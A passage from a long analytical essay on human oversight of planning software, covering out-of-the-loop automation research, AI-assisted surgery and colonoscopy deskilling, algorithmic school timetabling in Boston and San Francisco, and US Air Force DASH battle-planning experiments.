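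Neither kind of statement can cover gaps in the program's information that the program cannot detect. A planner can report uncertainty about fog because its model includes fog. If the commander's priorities have changed and nobody has entered the change, the planner may report high confidence in a plan that no longer serves any purpose. Only someone who knows about the change can spot the mistake, and only from the reasons given for the plan.

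### From students to professional operators

Recent work still relies on students. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) examines whether people should be able to choose how much explanation they see. In its first experiment, 73 undergraduates selected vehicles for 150 missions. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) examines whether explanations work differently when the program recommends an option than when it only supplies information. That question is also relevant to Miller's proposal to give people evidence about each option without recommending one.

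Tatasciore and colleagues cite studies of experts in fields such as automated driving, nuclear power and ship navigation, and report that performance generally improved with more explanation. But the experts often supervised a system and intervened when necessary, whereas the students accepted or rejected one proposal after another. One of the cited studies, by Sadler and colleagues (2016), examined pilots' trust in a flight planner and their agreement with it, but agreement alone can't show whether people accept more of the good plans or more plans regardless of quality.

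In the experiments, Plan B was right when Plan A was wrong, so a student who noticed the program's mistake could choose a good plan instead. In professional work, both plans may lack the same information, just as several routes can rely on one bad forecast, so an operator may correctly reject Plan A and then choose a Plan B that is no better.

An operator in that position needs to be able to correct the planner as well as refuse its advice. The students in the two base-defence experiments could only choose plan A or B. IMPACT, the US Department of Defense project behind the experiments, developed a separate interface that lets trained military personnel ask why the program favours a plan, revise the constraints it considers and have it plan again.

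## What people stop understanding when the machine proposes

To correct a planner, a person has to notice its mistake and know the situation well enough to say what should replace the plan. Suppose a surgeon is about to insert an electrode along a planned path, and drilling exposes a vein at the entry point. A surgeon who drew the path may remember that there was room a little farther back, but one who picked it from a list may have to start again from the scans during the operation.

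Unlike over-trust, this loss of understanding can occur even when people choose well, and it stays hidden until something changes. The pilots who flew the better side of a storm, for example, did so without looking at the wind. Endsley, a human-factors researcher, divides the problem into noticing that a system has failed and working out what state it is in. One of her examples is an airliner that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, possibly because the crew had entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees.

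How much the loss matters depends on how often plans have to change. Suppose, using invented figures, that a surgeon working by hand finds a good path in 80% of cases and, when something forces a change, a good replacement in 70%. With the program, the surgeon starts with a good path in 90% of cases but finds a good replacement in only 50%. If one plan in ten has to change, 86% of cases end well with the program, compared with 79% by hand. If more than a third of plans have to change, the surgeon does better without the program. Routes around a moving storm might come closer to that rate than electrode paths would.

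### Measuring what a person knows

The most direct way to measure what people understand is to stop the task without warning and ask them questions, such as where the drill is in relation to the nerve or which steps they have finished. Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique is a widely used version, and what it measures is usually called *situation awareness*. Its weakness is the choice of questions. Someone who has handed a job to a machine may sensibly not keep its details in mind, and not knowing them does no harm if they are on the screen when needed.

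Researchers can also switch the machine off and record how long people take to carry on without it, or how well they do. This test is closer to what matters in practice, but its results depend on surprise and skill at the manual task as well as understanding.

Testing people on new cases without the aid, weeks or months later, measures their skill, which is different from their knowledge of the case at hand. A superb surgeon may know little about a path that somebody else planned, while a novice who has just spent an hour on one patient's scans may know them very well. A computer planner could reduce people's skill without reducing their knowledge of the case, or the reverse.

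### When the expert system failed

Endsley and Kiris (1995) combined the first two methods in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. People made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning, and then the system failed. Before the failure, the person's level of control depended on the version of the task. With decision support, the system gave advice and the person chose among the options. In the more automated versions, the system chose, and the person could at most consent or veto.

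Low awareness was associated with slow decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept, and intermediate levels of automation were best for both awareness and recovery. Endsley and Kiris think awareness most likely fell because people shifted from active to passive processing, taking in less when they watched a program decide than when they decided for themselves.

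That is mildly encouraging for option sets, which leave the person something to decide. But awareness and decision time were only correlated, so a third factor, such as waning effort, could have affected both. A slow decision also isn't always a bad one. Advice on a navigation decision leaves the person more involved in the problem than a finished plan would, because someone who receives a finished plan hasn't made most of the decisions behind it.

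Barshi (2024) argues that people can easily stay in the loop if they know how to work the machine and its design lets them. In one of Barshi's examples, a process is mostly opaque to flight dispatchers, which leaves them outside the loop. A dispatcher could have five routes to choose from and still be outside the loop.

### Eighteen experiments on degrees of automation

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The work had four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it did more at one stage or took on a later one.

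Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the versions within each experiment, treating differences that weren't significant as ties. They calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. It is +1 if every step up in automation raised the score and −1 if every step lowered it.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau | One-sided p |
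|---|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Main task after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

With more automation, people did routine work better but coped worse when the automation stopped. The evidence for better routine work is solid. The evidence for worse coping is weaker, since a two-sided test would roughly double the p-values, to about 0.06 for the breakdown and 0.10 for awareness of the situation. Five of the nine breakdown experiments found that people coped worse after more automation, three found essentially no relation, and one found that they coped better. The findings on awareness were also mixed, with two experiments going against the trend toward lower awareness. One of them was *Level of automation effects on performance, situation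 awareness and workload*, in which people knew more about the situation when the machine did the selecting.

Tau also gives only the direction of an effect. A fall from 90% to 85% counts as much as a fall from 90% to 40% if both are significant, so these averages can't replace the surgeon's invented figures above.

The awareness row also needs care because, where an experiment had no direct test of awareness, Onnasch and colleagues counted errors such as following wrong advice as signs of low awareness. This is a reasonable way to use every available experiment, but it combines over-trust and reduced understanding in one number. A person can understand a situation very well and still follow bad advice, as some of the pilots near San Antonio may have done.

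The finding most relevant to option sets comes from six of the experiments, comparing systems that interpret information with systems that select an action. Their average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, far worse than the −0.34 for the whole collection. Onnasch and colleagues conclude that people who may have to take over should keep some part in selecting and carrying out actions.

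This rule is plausible, but very little evidence supports it. Only two of the six experiments contributed a figure for what happened after a breakdown, and the same research group, which included two of the meta-analysis's authors, ran both. The average for the other seven breakdown experiments is about −0.17. The command-post experiment by Rovira and colleagues, which used ranked lists of pairings, was among the six but contributed no figure for what happened after a breakdown.

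The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. None of the experiments let the automation fail during practice, which might reduce the drop in performance when it later breaks down. "Breakdown" here means that the automation stopped altogether and the person did the whole job by hand. A surgeon whose chosen path turns out to be blocked has a narrower and perhaps easier problem.

Jamieson and Skraaning object to how such results are used. They accept that Onnasch and colleagues selected the studies by reasonable criteria, but doubt that anyone can deduce from them how people will perform with a complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can predict from the parts, so they would rather study each setting and build principles up from there. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the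 trade-off, which he helped to formulate, and argues that simplifying it in some places and elaborating it in others can answer some of the doubts about its use in design. The objection is a serious one for planning software, because hardly any of the pooled experiments resembled an expert choosing a plan. The trade-off is a good reason to measure takeover with such software, but it can't replace the measurement.

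### A drill that stops itself

Surgery provides a closer test, though of a different kind of aid. In a mastoidectomy, the surgeon drills away infected bone behind the ear, close to the facial nerve and a large vein. With *navigated control*, somebody first marks the safe working area on the patient's scan. During the operation, a camera system tracks the drill, and the computer stops it at the edge of that area. Researchers in Berlin and Leipzig published two experiments with this system in 2011. They used artificial skulls with sensors in the structures that a surgeon must not touch.

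In the first experiment, 14 advanced medical students and new doctors each operated once with the system and once without it. They injured the vein in three of the 14 unaided operations and nothing in the aided ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The aided operations took 100 minutes on average, compared with 64 for the unaided ones, and participants rated their workload higher (13.5 out of 20, compared with 9.3). Frustration accounted for most of the difference in workload. The drill kept stopping for technical reasons, for example when the camera could no longer track it, and participants had to look up from the microscope to find out why. Even so, their heart rates were lower with the system than without it.

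The researchers interrupted each operation after a set step and asked four kinds of question. People did about equally well with and without the system at judging their distance from the danger zones, naming the steps they had completed and estimating the time left. With the system, they did worse on questions about the patient's anatomy, averaging 1.0 correct answers out of 3 compared with 1.64 unaided.

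One difference out of four is weak evidence, especially since a two-sided test would give it a p-value of nearly 0.10. It is still interesting because the missing knowledge included the position of the vein that the system was meant to protect. The constant interruptions could also explain the difference, in which case a system that interrupted less might not cause this harm.

In the second experiment, on learning, twenty-one medical students practised the operation five times, ten by hand and eleven with the system, and then everyone operated without it. The researchers had expected the aided group to do worse. Both groups improved, and nobody injured anything in the final test. Students named more of the steps they had completed (6.7 out of 7, up from 5.6) and answered more of the anatomy questions (2.0 out of 3, up from 1.1). Their estimates of the time left were wrong by about 2 minutes,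 down from 11, and none of these gains depended on how they had practised.

The experiment had about ten people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The groups did differ somewhat in how much the quality of the finished operation improved, though not significantly (p < 0.10). Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea that any help during training stops people from learning.

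The researchers suggest that the system worked like training wheels. The students made every cut themselves, with a direct view of the bone, and the computer intervened only at the border. In keyhole surgery, where the surgeon sees less, they think trainees might rely on the system more. A planner that returns complete electrode paths leaves a trainee even less to practise, so the encouraging result may not apply to it. A planner would be more like navigated control if it let the trainee draw the path and gave a warning only when the path came too near a vessel, much as a critiquing system does.

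Seven experienced surgeons later tried the same operation by hand and with navigated control. They again took longer with the system, but they did better work and showed less physical strain.

### Colonoscopies on the days without AI

The effect of months of working with a machine is harder to study, because few hospitals measure how their experts perform without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports such measurements from four Polish centres. The task was detection rather than choosing among plans. A doctor moves a camera through the bowel looking for polyps, and the AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. The standard measure is the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

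The centres introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a trial, and after that the examination date determined whether it was switched on. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed both sets, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

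| | Examinations | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points was statistically significant (95% interval, 1.6 to 10.5) and remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. A commentary in the same journal called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling (quoted in Healthcare in Europe, 2025).

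The study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so it can't establish that AI deskilled them. Other changes that winter could be responsible. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The last row of the table also raises doubts about the deskilling account. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived. That difference wasn't significant, but it is what one would expect if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

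Five of the 19 doctors were women, and their adenoma detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If each group had kept its old rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more of the later examinations, roughly two thirds of them done by women. The researchers acknowledge that the high starting rates may partly have drifted back towards the average by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which arguably matters more to patients, didn't change.

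Even if the fall was real, it might not reflect a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months, so their skills probably didn't drift for unrelated reasons. If so, the doctors are also unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise a polyp in that time. A change in attention is more plausible. The researchers themselves suggest that doctors became less focused without the AI, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when the AI was running.

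In a reply published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more hopeful reading, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and put their effort elsewhere, perhaps into exposing the whole surface of the bowel. The Polish data can't show whether the doctors did anything else better. Van de Sande and colleagues consider reallocation dangerous only if nobody preserves the abilities needed when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work with it switched off. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov are more worried, especially about trainees, who might learn to look for the computer's marks instead of for polyps.

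In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two colleagues describe the study as a source of hypotheses and call for rigorous trials. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on colonoscopy data from Okumura and colleagues, draws the opposite conclusion, that doctors keep learning while they use the AI. Whether these tools make experienced doctors worse remains an open question.

### Repairing a plan that somebody else drew

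Little of this evidence applies directly to choosing among computer-generated plans. The colonoscopy study is about detection. The drill enforces a boundary while the surgeon does the work. Only nine of the pooled experiments tested how people take over from the automation, all of them after it had broken down completely. But when people choose among plans, too, good results with an aid probably reveal little about how they will manage without it, so a hospital or airline that wants to know has to test them without the aid.

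It is less clear whether choosing from a list keeps people involved enough. Onnasch and colleagues attribute the benefit of selecting one's own actions to the *generation effect*, which is that people remember things they have produced better than things they have only read. But a surgeon who picks path C hasn't produced it, so if the benefit depends on producing the plan, five options may protect understanding hardly better than one.

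However, comparing computer-generated plans may prepare a surgeon for surprises. A surgeon who has compared three plans already knows two other routes, and one of them may work if an unexpected vein blocks the chosen one. A surgeon who drew a single route may have no alternative ready. Comparison only helps in this way if the plans differ enough, because near-copies would all meet the same vein.

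An experiment could settle this, but none of the studies above comes close to it. Researchers would randomly assign experts to draw up a plan, choose among several dissimilar plans, or approve a single suggestion. The situation would change while the experts were carrying out the plan, and the researchers would time and score the repair. Some plans are easier to repair than others, so the plan one expert drew up should be another expert's suggestion, so that both repair the same plan.

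The researchers would also have to decide whether the planner keeps running after the change. In practice it often would, and the quickest way to repair the plan is then to run the search again. A person's own understanding counts most when the program has no record of the problem, such as a vein missing from its map.

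## San Francisco's school timetable, chosen from computed alternatives

A surgeon or an oncologist usually chooses a plan for one patient at a time, but the few officials who choose a school district's timetable decide for tens of thousands of people, most of whom never see the alternatives. Boston approved a computed timetable in 2017 and withdrew it two weeks later. San Francisco introduced one in 2021, with help from two of the researchers who had worked on Boston's, and involved officials in a different way.

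### Three schools sharing buses

A district can't easily set start times one school at a time, because the same bus often serves several schools in turn. In an invented example, Elm School needs 10 buses, Oak needs 8 and Pine needs 6, and a bus can finish one school's run in time to serve another that starts 50 minutes later. The district needs enough buses for its busiest start time, which means 24 if all three schools start together but only 10 if they start 50 minutes apart.

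| 7:50 | 8:40 | 9:30 | Buses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Elm, Oak, Pine | – | 24 |
| Oak | Elm, Pine | – | 16 |
| Elm | Oak, Pine | – | 14 |
| Elm | Oak | Pine | 10 |

Moving Pine from 9:30 to 8:40 requires four extra buses if Elm starts at 7:50 and Oak at 8:40, six if Elm and Oak swap start times, and none if both start at 7:50. Pine's principal therefore can't know how many buses the move would add without seeing the whole timetable. In a real district, that also depends on where the schools and the students' homes are. The number of possible timetables grows quickly with the number of schools. With three start times, 10 schools have 59,049 possible timetables, and San Francisco's 133 schools have about 10⁶³.

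Now suppose all three schools want 8:40. There are six ways to give each school its own start time, and all six need 10 buses. Moving the 8:40 start from Oak to Elm helps Elm but hurts Oak, so if each school's preference counts as an objective, neither timetable dominates the other. A program can find all six, but somebody still has to decide which school gets 8:40.

### Boston's two-week timetable

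In 2017, Boston Public Schools held a contest to redesign its transport. The winners were Dimitris Bertsimas of MIT and his doctoral students Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin. Their program produced new bus routes and a new timetable. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, describes what followed in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019).

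The new timetable was meant to start high schools later so that teenagers could sleep more, get younger children home earlier, save money, and share out the popular start times more fairly. Under the old timetable, white students were the only racial group whose most common start time was between 8 and 9 a.m., and 39% of them started then. Under the new one, about 54% of each major group would have done so. The new timetable could have saved the district up to $15 million a year.

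But the plan changed the start times of 84% of schools, some by two hours or more. Some elementary schools moved from 9:30 to 7:15. Parents with children at different schools faced as many as three bus schedules, and others worried about paying for after-school care or about teenagers' jobs. More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan.

The MIT team noticed that most critics at a crowded school committee meeting came from wealthier parts of the city. But the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice also opposed the plan, because poorer households would find it hard to adjust. The district abandoned the timetable but kept the new bus routes, which saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year.

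The district had consulted about 10,000 people, partly through 17 community meetings. Goodman argues that in these consultations families couldn't see how their own days would change or try out the model. Officials could see a policy's effects much better. Will Eger of Boston Public Schools, interviewed in Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019), called it "eye opening" to see how a policy would affect costs, equity and numbers of students.

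Boston's program could also have supplied alternatives. It could find timetables on the Pareto front of several criteria drawn from community feedback, according to *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, an article from INFORMS, the professional association for operations research. In September 2018, nine months after the plan was dropped, the Boston Globe published an interactive article that let readers compare the effects of different timetables.

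Joichi Ito, then a professor at MIT, thought people who understood the program's goals would have agreed that the new timetable was better on the whole. He may have been right, but a parent can believe a timetable is better for the city and still fight a 7:15 start. Goodman accepts that too many families might have rejected the change however well anyone explained it. In Saint Paul, a proposal to start elementary schools earlier met so much opposition that the school board postponed it several times, according to Education Next's *How To Make School Start Later*. So the early starts probably account for much of the anger in Boston.

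Other people in Boston thought critics were blaming the program for the instructions officials had given it. In *Don't blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked* (2017), the parents' group QUEST asked whether the city had sacrificed families' needs to save money. The program could have searched again with more weight on stable start times, though Goodman notes that this would have made the schedule less equitable.

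### Thousands of timetables in a spreadsheet

San Francisco's chief of operations asked Delarue for help in December 2020. The city's schools started at up to 18 different times, and from 2022 a new California law would require most middle schools to start no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30. Delarue, Lian and Martin (2025) describe their method in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works, gives further details.

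1. The researchers replaced Boston's detailed model of bus routes with a much simpler estimate of transport costs. The new program could produce a timetable for a given set of priorities in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston.
2. They generated a few thousand varied timetables that were near-optimal on cost, an approach that goes back to Brill, Chang and Hopkins.
3. They built a tool in a Google spreadsheet, where officials ticked boxes to set constraints and got the best timetables that met them.
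4. Officials compared the effects on transport costs, existing routines and community preferences, then changed the constraints and looked again.

The three invented schools show what an official might learn this way. Six timetables need only 10 buses. If the official rules out a 7:50 start for Pine, four of them remain, and if the official also rules it out for Elm, two remain. If Oak can't start at 7:50 either, all six are ruled out, and the remaining timetables need at least 14 buses. The official can then decide whether avoiding 7:50 starts is worth four more buses.

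A rough cost estimate makes this exploration quick, but it can mislead. As with the radiotherapy sliders, a plan that looks acceptable on the screen may change when someone works out the details. A district would therefore have to calculate full bus routes for its favourite timetables before choosing one.

San Francisco settled on its timetable by April 2021, with starts at 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. Many elementary schools near one another now finished at the same time so their teachers could attend training. The law effectively kept high schools and most middle schools out of the 7:50 slot, so mostly younger children had the earliest start, as in Boston's plan.

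### The cost of waiting for another team

In an earlier abstract of *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Lian calls the underlying difficulty a "chicken-and-egg dilemma". Officials know what a good timetable should achieve but can't compute one, and the researchers who can compute one don't know the policy well enough to set the objectives, so each group has to wait for the other.

Delarue and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of two such teams. They conclude that making the teams less dependent on each other helps more than making either one more productive. A made-up example, much cruder than their model, shows why this could be true. Suppose officials need to try 40 ideas. Each idea takes an hour of their time, half an hour of computing, and three working days for the request and its answer to pass between the teams.

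| Arrangement | Working days (8 hours each) |
|---|---|
| As described | 127.5 |
| Computing takes no time | 125 |
| Officials think twice as fast | 125 |
| Officials run the program themselves | 7.5 |

The researchers advise investing in better interactive tools before faster algorithms. That advice is sound if waiting takes up most of the time, as it does here, but San Francisco needed both. The fast program mattered mostly because it made a usable tool possible. If each idea took half an hour to compute, officials working alone might give up after trying five.

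### Savings, satisfaction and dissatisfaction

All 133 schools changed their times in August 2021. The researchers put the transport savings at nearly $5.5 million a year and believe this was the first time optimisation had led to a successful change of school start times in the United States. The times 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30 still appear in SFUSD's *School Start and End Times for 2025-26*.

The evidence about satisfaction comes from a 2022 survey of about 27,000 parents and staff. A majority approved of the changes, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher. But the survey covered only elementary school families and staff, not the high school students whose sleep was the main reason for the law.

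*Surprise?* (Patel, 2023), a student poster on the survey, reports 6,304 responses, with an average satisfaction of 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. The 27,000 may be the number of people who received the survey, in which case about 23% replied. That would fit the poster's response rates for individual schools, which ranged from under 10% to almost 50%. Alternatively, the poster may cover only some of the responses.

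| Start time the parent's school received | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Parent's first choice | 4.09 |
| Parent's second choice | 2.73 |
| Parent's third choice | 1.84 |

If everyone who gave a rating belonged to one of these groups, we can infer from the overall average that between 39% and 63% got their first choice. The survey therefore reflects which start time people got at least as much as whether the district chose well. A different timetable from the same spreadsheet could have produced a similar average but left different people unhappy.

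Satisfaction also differed by race. Asian respondents averaged 3.41 and white respondents 3.24, while African American respondents averaged 2.98, just below neutral. Patel reweighted the responses to match the district's population, which barely changed the overall average. Reweighting by race or school can't correct for unhappy parents being more or less likely to reply. Respondents at schools with higher response rates were slightly less satisfied, which hints that unhappy parents replied more often and that the true average was somewhat higher.

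### Did the tool make the difference?

Two of the researchers worked in both San Francisco and Boston, but San Francisco's circumstances made change easier. The city had a legal deadline, so it couldn't keep its old timetable for long. The pandemic had also closed its classrooms, and families already had to rebuild their routines when schools reopened. Boston had neither advantage, and it also set out to share the popular start times more equally among racial groups, which was bound to take them away from some families.

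Boston did give families more notice than San Francisco, about nine months compared with about four, so a lack of warning can't by itself explain Boston's failure.

Other California districts would make a better comparison, because the same law applied to them. Terra Ziporyn of the campaign group Start School Later points out in LAist's *Do later school start times help California students?* that most had no dedicated consultants. Some found the change "too hard and too expensive", but the law took effect statewide anyway. This suggests a district under legal pressure can change its start times without such a tool, though perhaps at higher cost or with more disruption. The same article describes a study that found longer sleep and better test scores after the law took effect. San Francisco can't credit those benefits to the spreadsheet, because any lawful timetable would have started high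 schools later.

The savings are easier to connect to the program, because staggering start times directly reduces the number of buses needed. It is less certain how much of the $5.5 million saved each year depended on officials exploring the computed alternatives. Any sensible assignment of schools to three well-spaced start times, instead of the previous 18, might have saved much of it.

The people who built the tool also evaluated it, and they had no comparison district that didn't use it. These are reasons for caution about the claim that interactive exploration made the timetable acceptable, though not for doubting the new times or the survey's figures. A state could test this claim by offering the tool to a random half of the districts that must change their start times, then comparing costs, complaints and reversals between the two groups.

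### Who decides which timetables officials see

Before officials ticked any boxes, the researchers had narrowed an enormous number of timetables down to a few thousand. Delarue says they wanted solutions that were "good enough" and wouldn't go far over the bus budget. That filter is reasonable, but it is also a policy decision. If a program for the three invented schools kept only timetables within 10% of the minimum cost, it would hide every timetable that needs more than 11 buses. Officials would never see that Oak and Pine could both start at 8:40 with four extra buses, so whoever set the limit would have decided that this wasn't worth the money.

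The accounts also differ on who used the tool. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) attributes Boston's failure to people feeling excluded and includes parents and principals among those who explored San Francisco's options. The 2025 paper's abstract mentions only policymakers, and the press release mentions district leaders. If parents didn't use the tool, most San Francisco families were in much the same position as Boston's, and inclusion can't explain why they accepted the result.

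Goodman proposes a tool that shows a family how changing its own school's start time would affect everyone else. This would come closer to real inclusion by giving families a way to question a decision, which petitions and satisfaction surveys don't do. It could also set neighbourhoods against one another, because each would see which other schools' start times prevent it from getting the one it wants.

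Exploring alternatives may also change what people want. Delarue and colleagues say that the experts faced objectives that were "not even well-defined, let alone prioritized", and that the tool helped them identify their priorities. This fits the research Osika and colleagues cite, in which people work out their preferences as they choose. But when an official drops a demand after exploring, the final choice alone doesn't show whether they learned what they would have to give up to meet it, or abandoned it because the filter had removed every timetable that met it.

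Drossman and colleagues tested a related idea on a simplified version of the San Francisco problem with 10 schools. Language models played stakeholders such as parents and principals, each with a hidden formula for valuing timetables, and talked to another language model that could run an optimisation program. Over nearly 3,500 conversations, the stakeholders ended up with the best possible timetable 65% of the time. With only one exchange, they did so 17% of the time, even if they tried to explain everything at the start.

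The result is a good reason to let people respond to proposals and to judge planning software on whole conversations. It is weaker evidence about how preferences form, because each simulated stakeholder's formula stayed the same throughout, so the conversations only brought out preferences that already existed. To find out whether real officials' preferences change, researchers could ask them to write down their priorities before and after using the tool, and give some of them a set of timetables with a looser limit on cost. If those officials kept demands that the others dropped, the cost limit would have shaped what officials said they wanted.

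## Military staff and machine-made courses of action

A military staff may have only minutes to choose a *course of action*, whereas San Francisco's officials had about four months to explore their timetables. A course of action is one possible way to carry out a mission, setting out who does what, in what order and with what support. Col. John Ohlund of the US Air Force, quoted by the US military's media service DVIDS, gives the example of a bomber that could approach its target from several directions. Each approach has its own risks and needs different support, such as refuelling, reconnaissance or attacks on air defences.

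In 2025 the Air Force held three experiments in Las Vegas to find out how much of this planning a computer could do. The series was called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies had about two weeks to build tools, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, then tried them in simulated missions.

| Experiment | Task for the software | Software teams | Operators |
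|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April | List the actions that are possible, permitted and desirable against something on the map | 4 companies, 1 military | US, Canada |
| DASH-2, July | Rank the weapons systems that could destroy a target | 6 companies, 1 military | US |
| DASH-3, September | Generate whole courses of action | 6 companies, 1 military | US, Canada, UK |

In DASH-1, battle managers first worked through a scenario without the new tools and then through a similar one with them. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, quotes Col. Christopher Cannon, who then led the team behind the series, as saying that average decision time fell sevenfold, that the software produced three times as many valid solutions, and that it made errors about as often as people did. Practice on the first scenario may explain some of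 the gain in speed, but probably not all of it.

DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes how, in DASH-2, an order to deal with a target appeared on the battle manager's screen, followed by the software's ranked list of weapons systems to choose from. The software often gave reasons for its ranking, which made battle managers more confident. That confidence is useful only if the ranking is right, since ranked lists did the most harm in the command-post experiment when the advice was wrong.

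### Ten plans in eight seconds

Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that runs DASH, gave reporters the best-known figures from DASH-2. Staff using traditional methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that as a 400-fold difference per plan. Claude added that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Ohlund reported a sixteenfold gain in speed and a thirtyfold gain in the number of solutions for the same experiment, so the two officers must have been measuring different things.

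Checking the plans also takes time. A team that receives ten plans after eight seconds can spend about 95 seconds on each before it has used the 16 minutes that the staff took to write three. The staff's plans also need checking, but people who have just written a plan already know what it assumes.

Two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, according to Ohlund. At ten seconds each, a person would need 50 minutes to read one program's solutions to a single problem and nearly 17 hours to read all 6,000. Nobody could have read them all during the exercise, so the ranking determined which solutions people were likely to consider.

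### When is the whole list sound?

If each option has the same probability *v* of being viable, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* options are viable is *vⁿ*. In DASH-2, about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid. At that rate, a list of ten would contain three invalid options on average, and all ten would be valid only 2.8% of the time. At 97%, the rate for the best system in DASH-3, all ten would be valid 74% of the time.

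A commander needs only one viable plan, though, and if each has a 70% chance of being viable, the chance that all ten fail is about six in a million. A staff officer who checked the plans in order and stopped at the first viable one would check only 1.4 on average. But stopping early gives up most of the benefit of having ten plans, because the officer can't compare them fairly without checking them all.

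The assumption that faults are independent is doubtful. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Claude gives the example of software that proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. A program with no rule about cloud will repeat that mistake in every plan that uses such weapons on a cloudy day. Ohlund said a single fix to the algorithm would have raised the 70% to more than 90%, so one cause accounted for at least about two thirds of that program's faults.

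At the extreme, a program with a 70% validity rate might get every option right on seven problems in ten and every option wrong on the other three. The table compares this case with one in which faults occur independently.

| | All ten options valid | No option valid |
|---|---|---|
| 70% valid, independent faults | 2.8% | 0.0006% |
| 70% valid, fully shared faults | 70% | 30% |
| 97% valid, independent faults | 74% | Almost never |
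| 97% valid, fully shared faults | 97% | 3% |

Shared faults make a completely sound list much more common, but they also produce lists with no sound plans, as when every flight route relies on the same bad forecast. Real programs presumably fall somewhere between the two extremes. An average rate can't show where, so the Air Force would have to publish the results for each problem.

Claude described the errors in DASH-2 as subtle. Anyone can see that a plan is wrong if it sends tanks on an air mission, but an infrared-guided weapon looks normal unless the reader checks the weather report and knows that cloud interferes with infrared guidance. Battle managers consider dozens of variables for each target, and any of them could conflict with some detail of the plan.

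The catch rates in this example are invented. Suppose a checker approves every valid plan and catches 80% of the faulty ones. If 70% of the plans are valid to begin with, about 8% of the approved plans will still be faulty. If the faults are subtle and the checker catches only 20% of them, that share rises to 26%. With a program that is right 97% of the time, only 2.4% of the approved plans would be faulty, even with the weaker checker. Better software would therefore help more than better checking, provided that the 97% holds up outside the experiment.

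### 97% for the software, 48% for people

According to Ohlund's account of DASH-3, 97% of the best system's courses of action were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the options people produced. The software took less than a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes.

Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in a January 2026 interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had chosen problems outside the operators' normal training. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with only two years' training. The operators usually work with classified networks and real performance data, but in the experiment they had unclassified approximations. The organisers also deliberately put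 them under time pressure.

People and programs received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data, but people often forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company with the best result had reformatted all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its program. Its 97% score therefore reflects a good deal of human preparation, and nobody did the equivalent for the battle managers.

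The comparison is also between the best of several programs and typical human performance. It would be fairer to use the average for all the programs or the result for the best human crew. The software's error rate was about the same as people's in the two earlier experiments, which suggests that the unfamiliar problems explain much of the gap in DASH-3.

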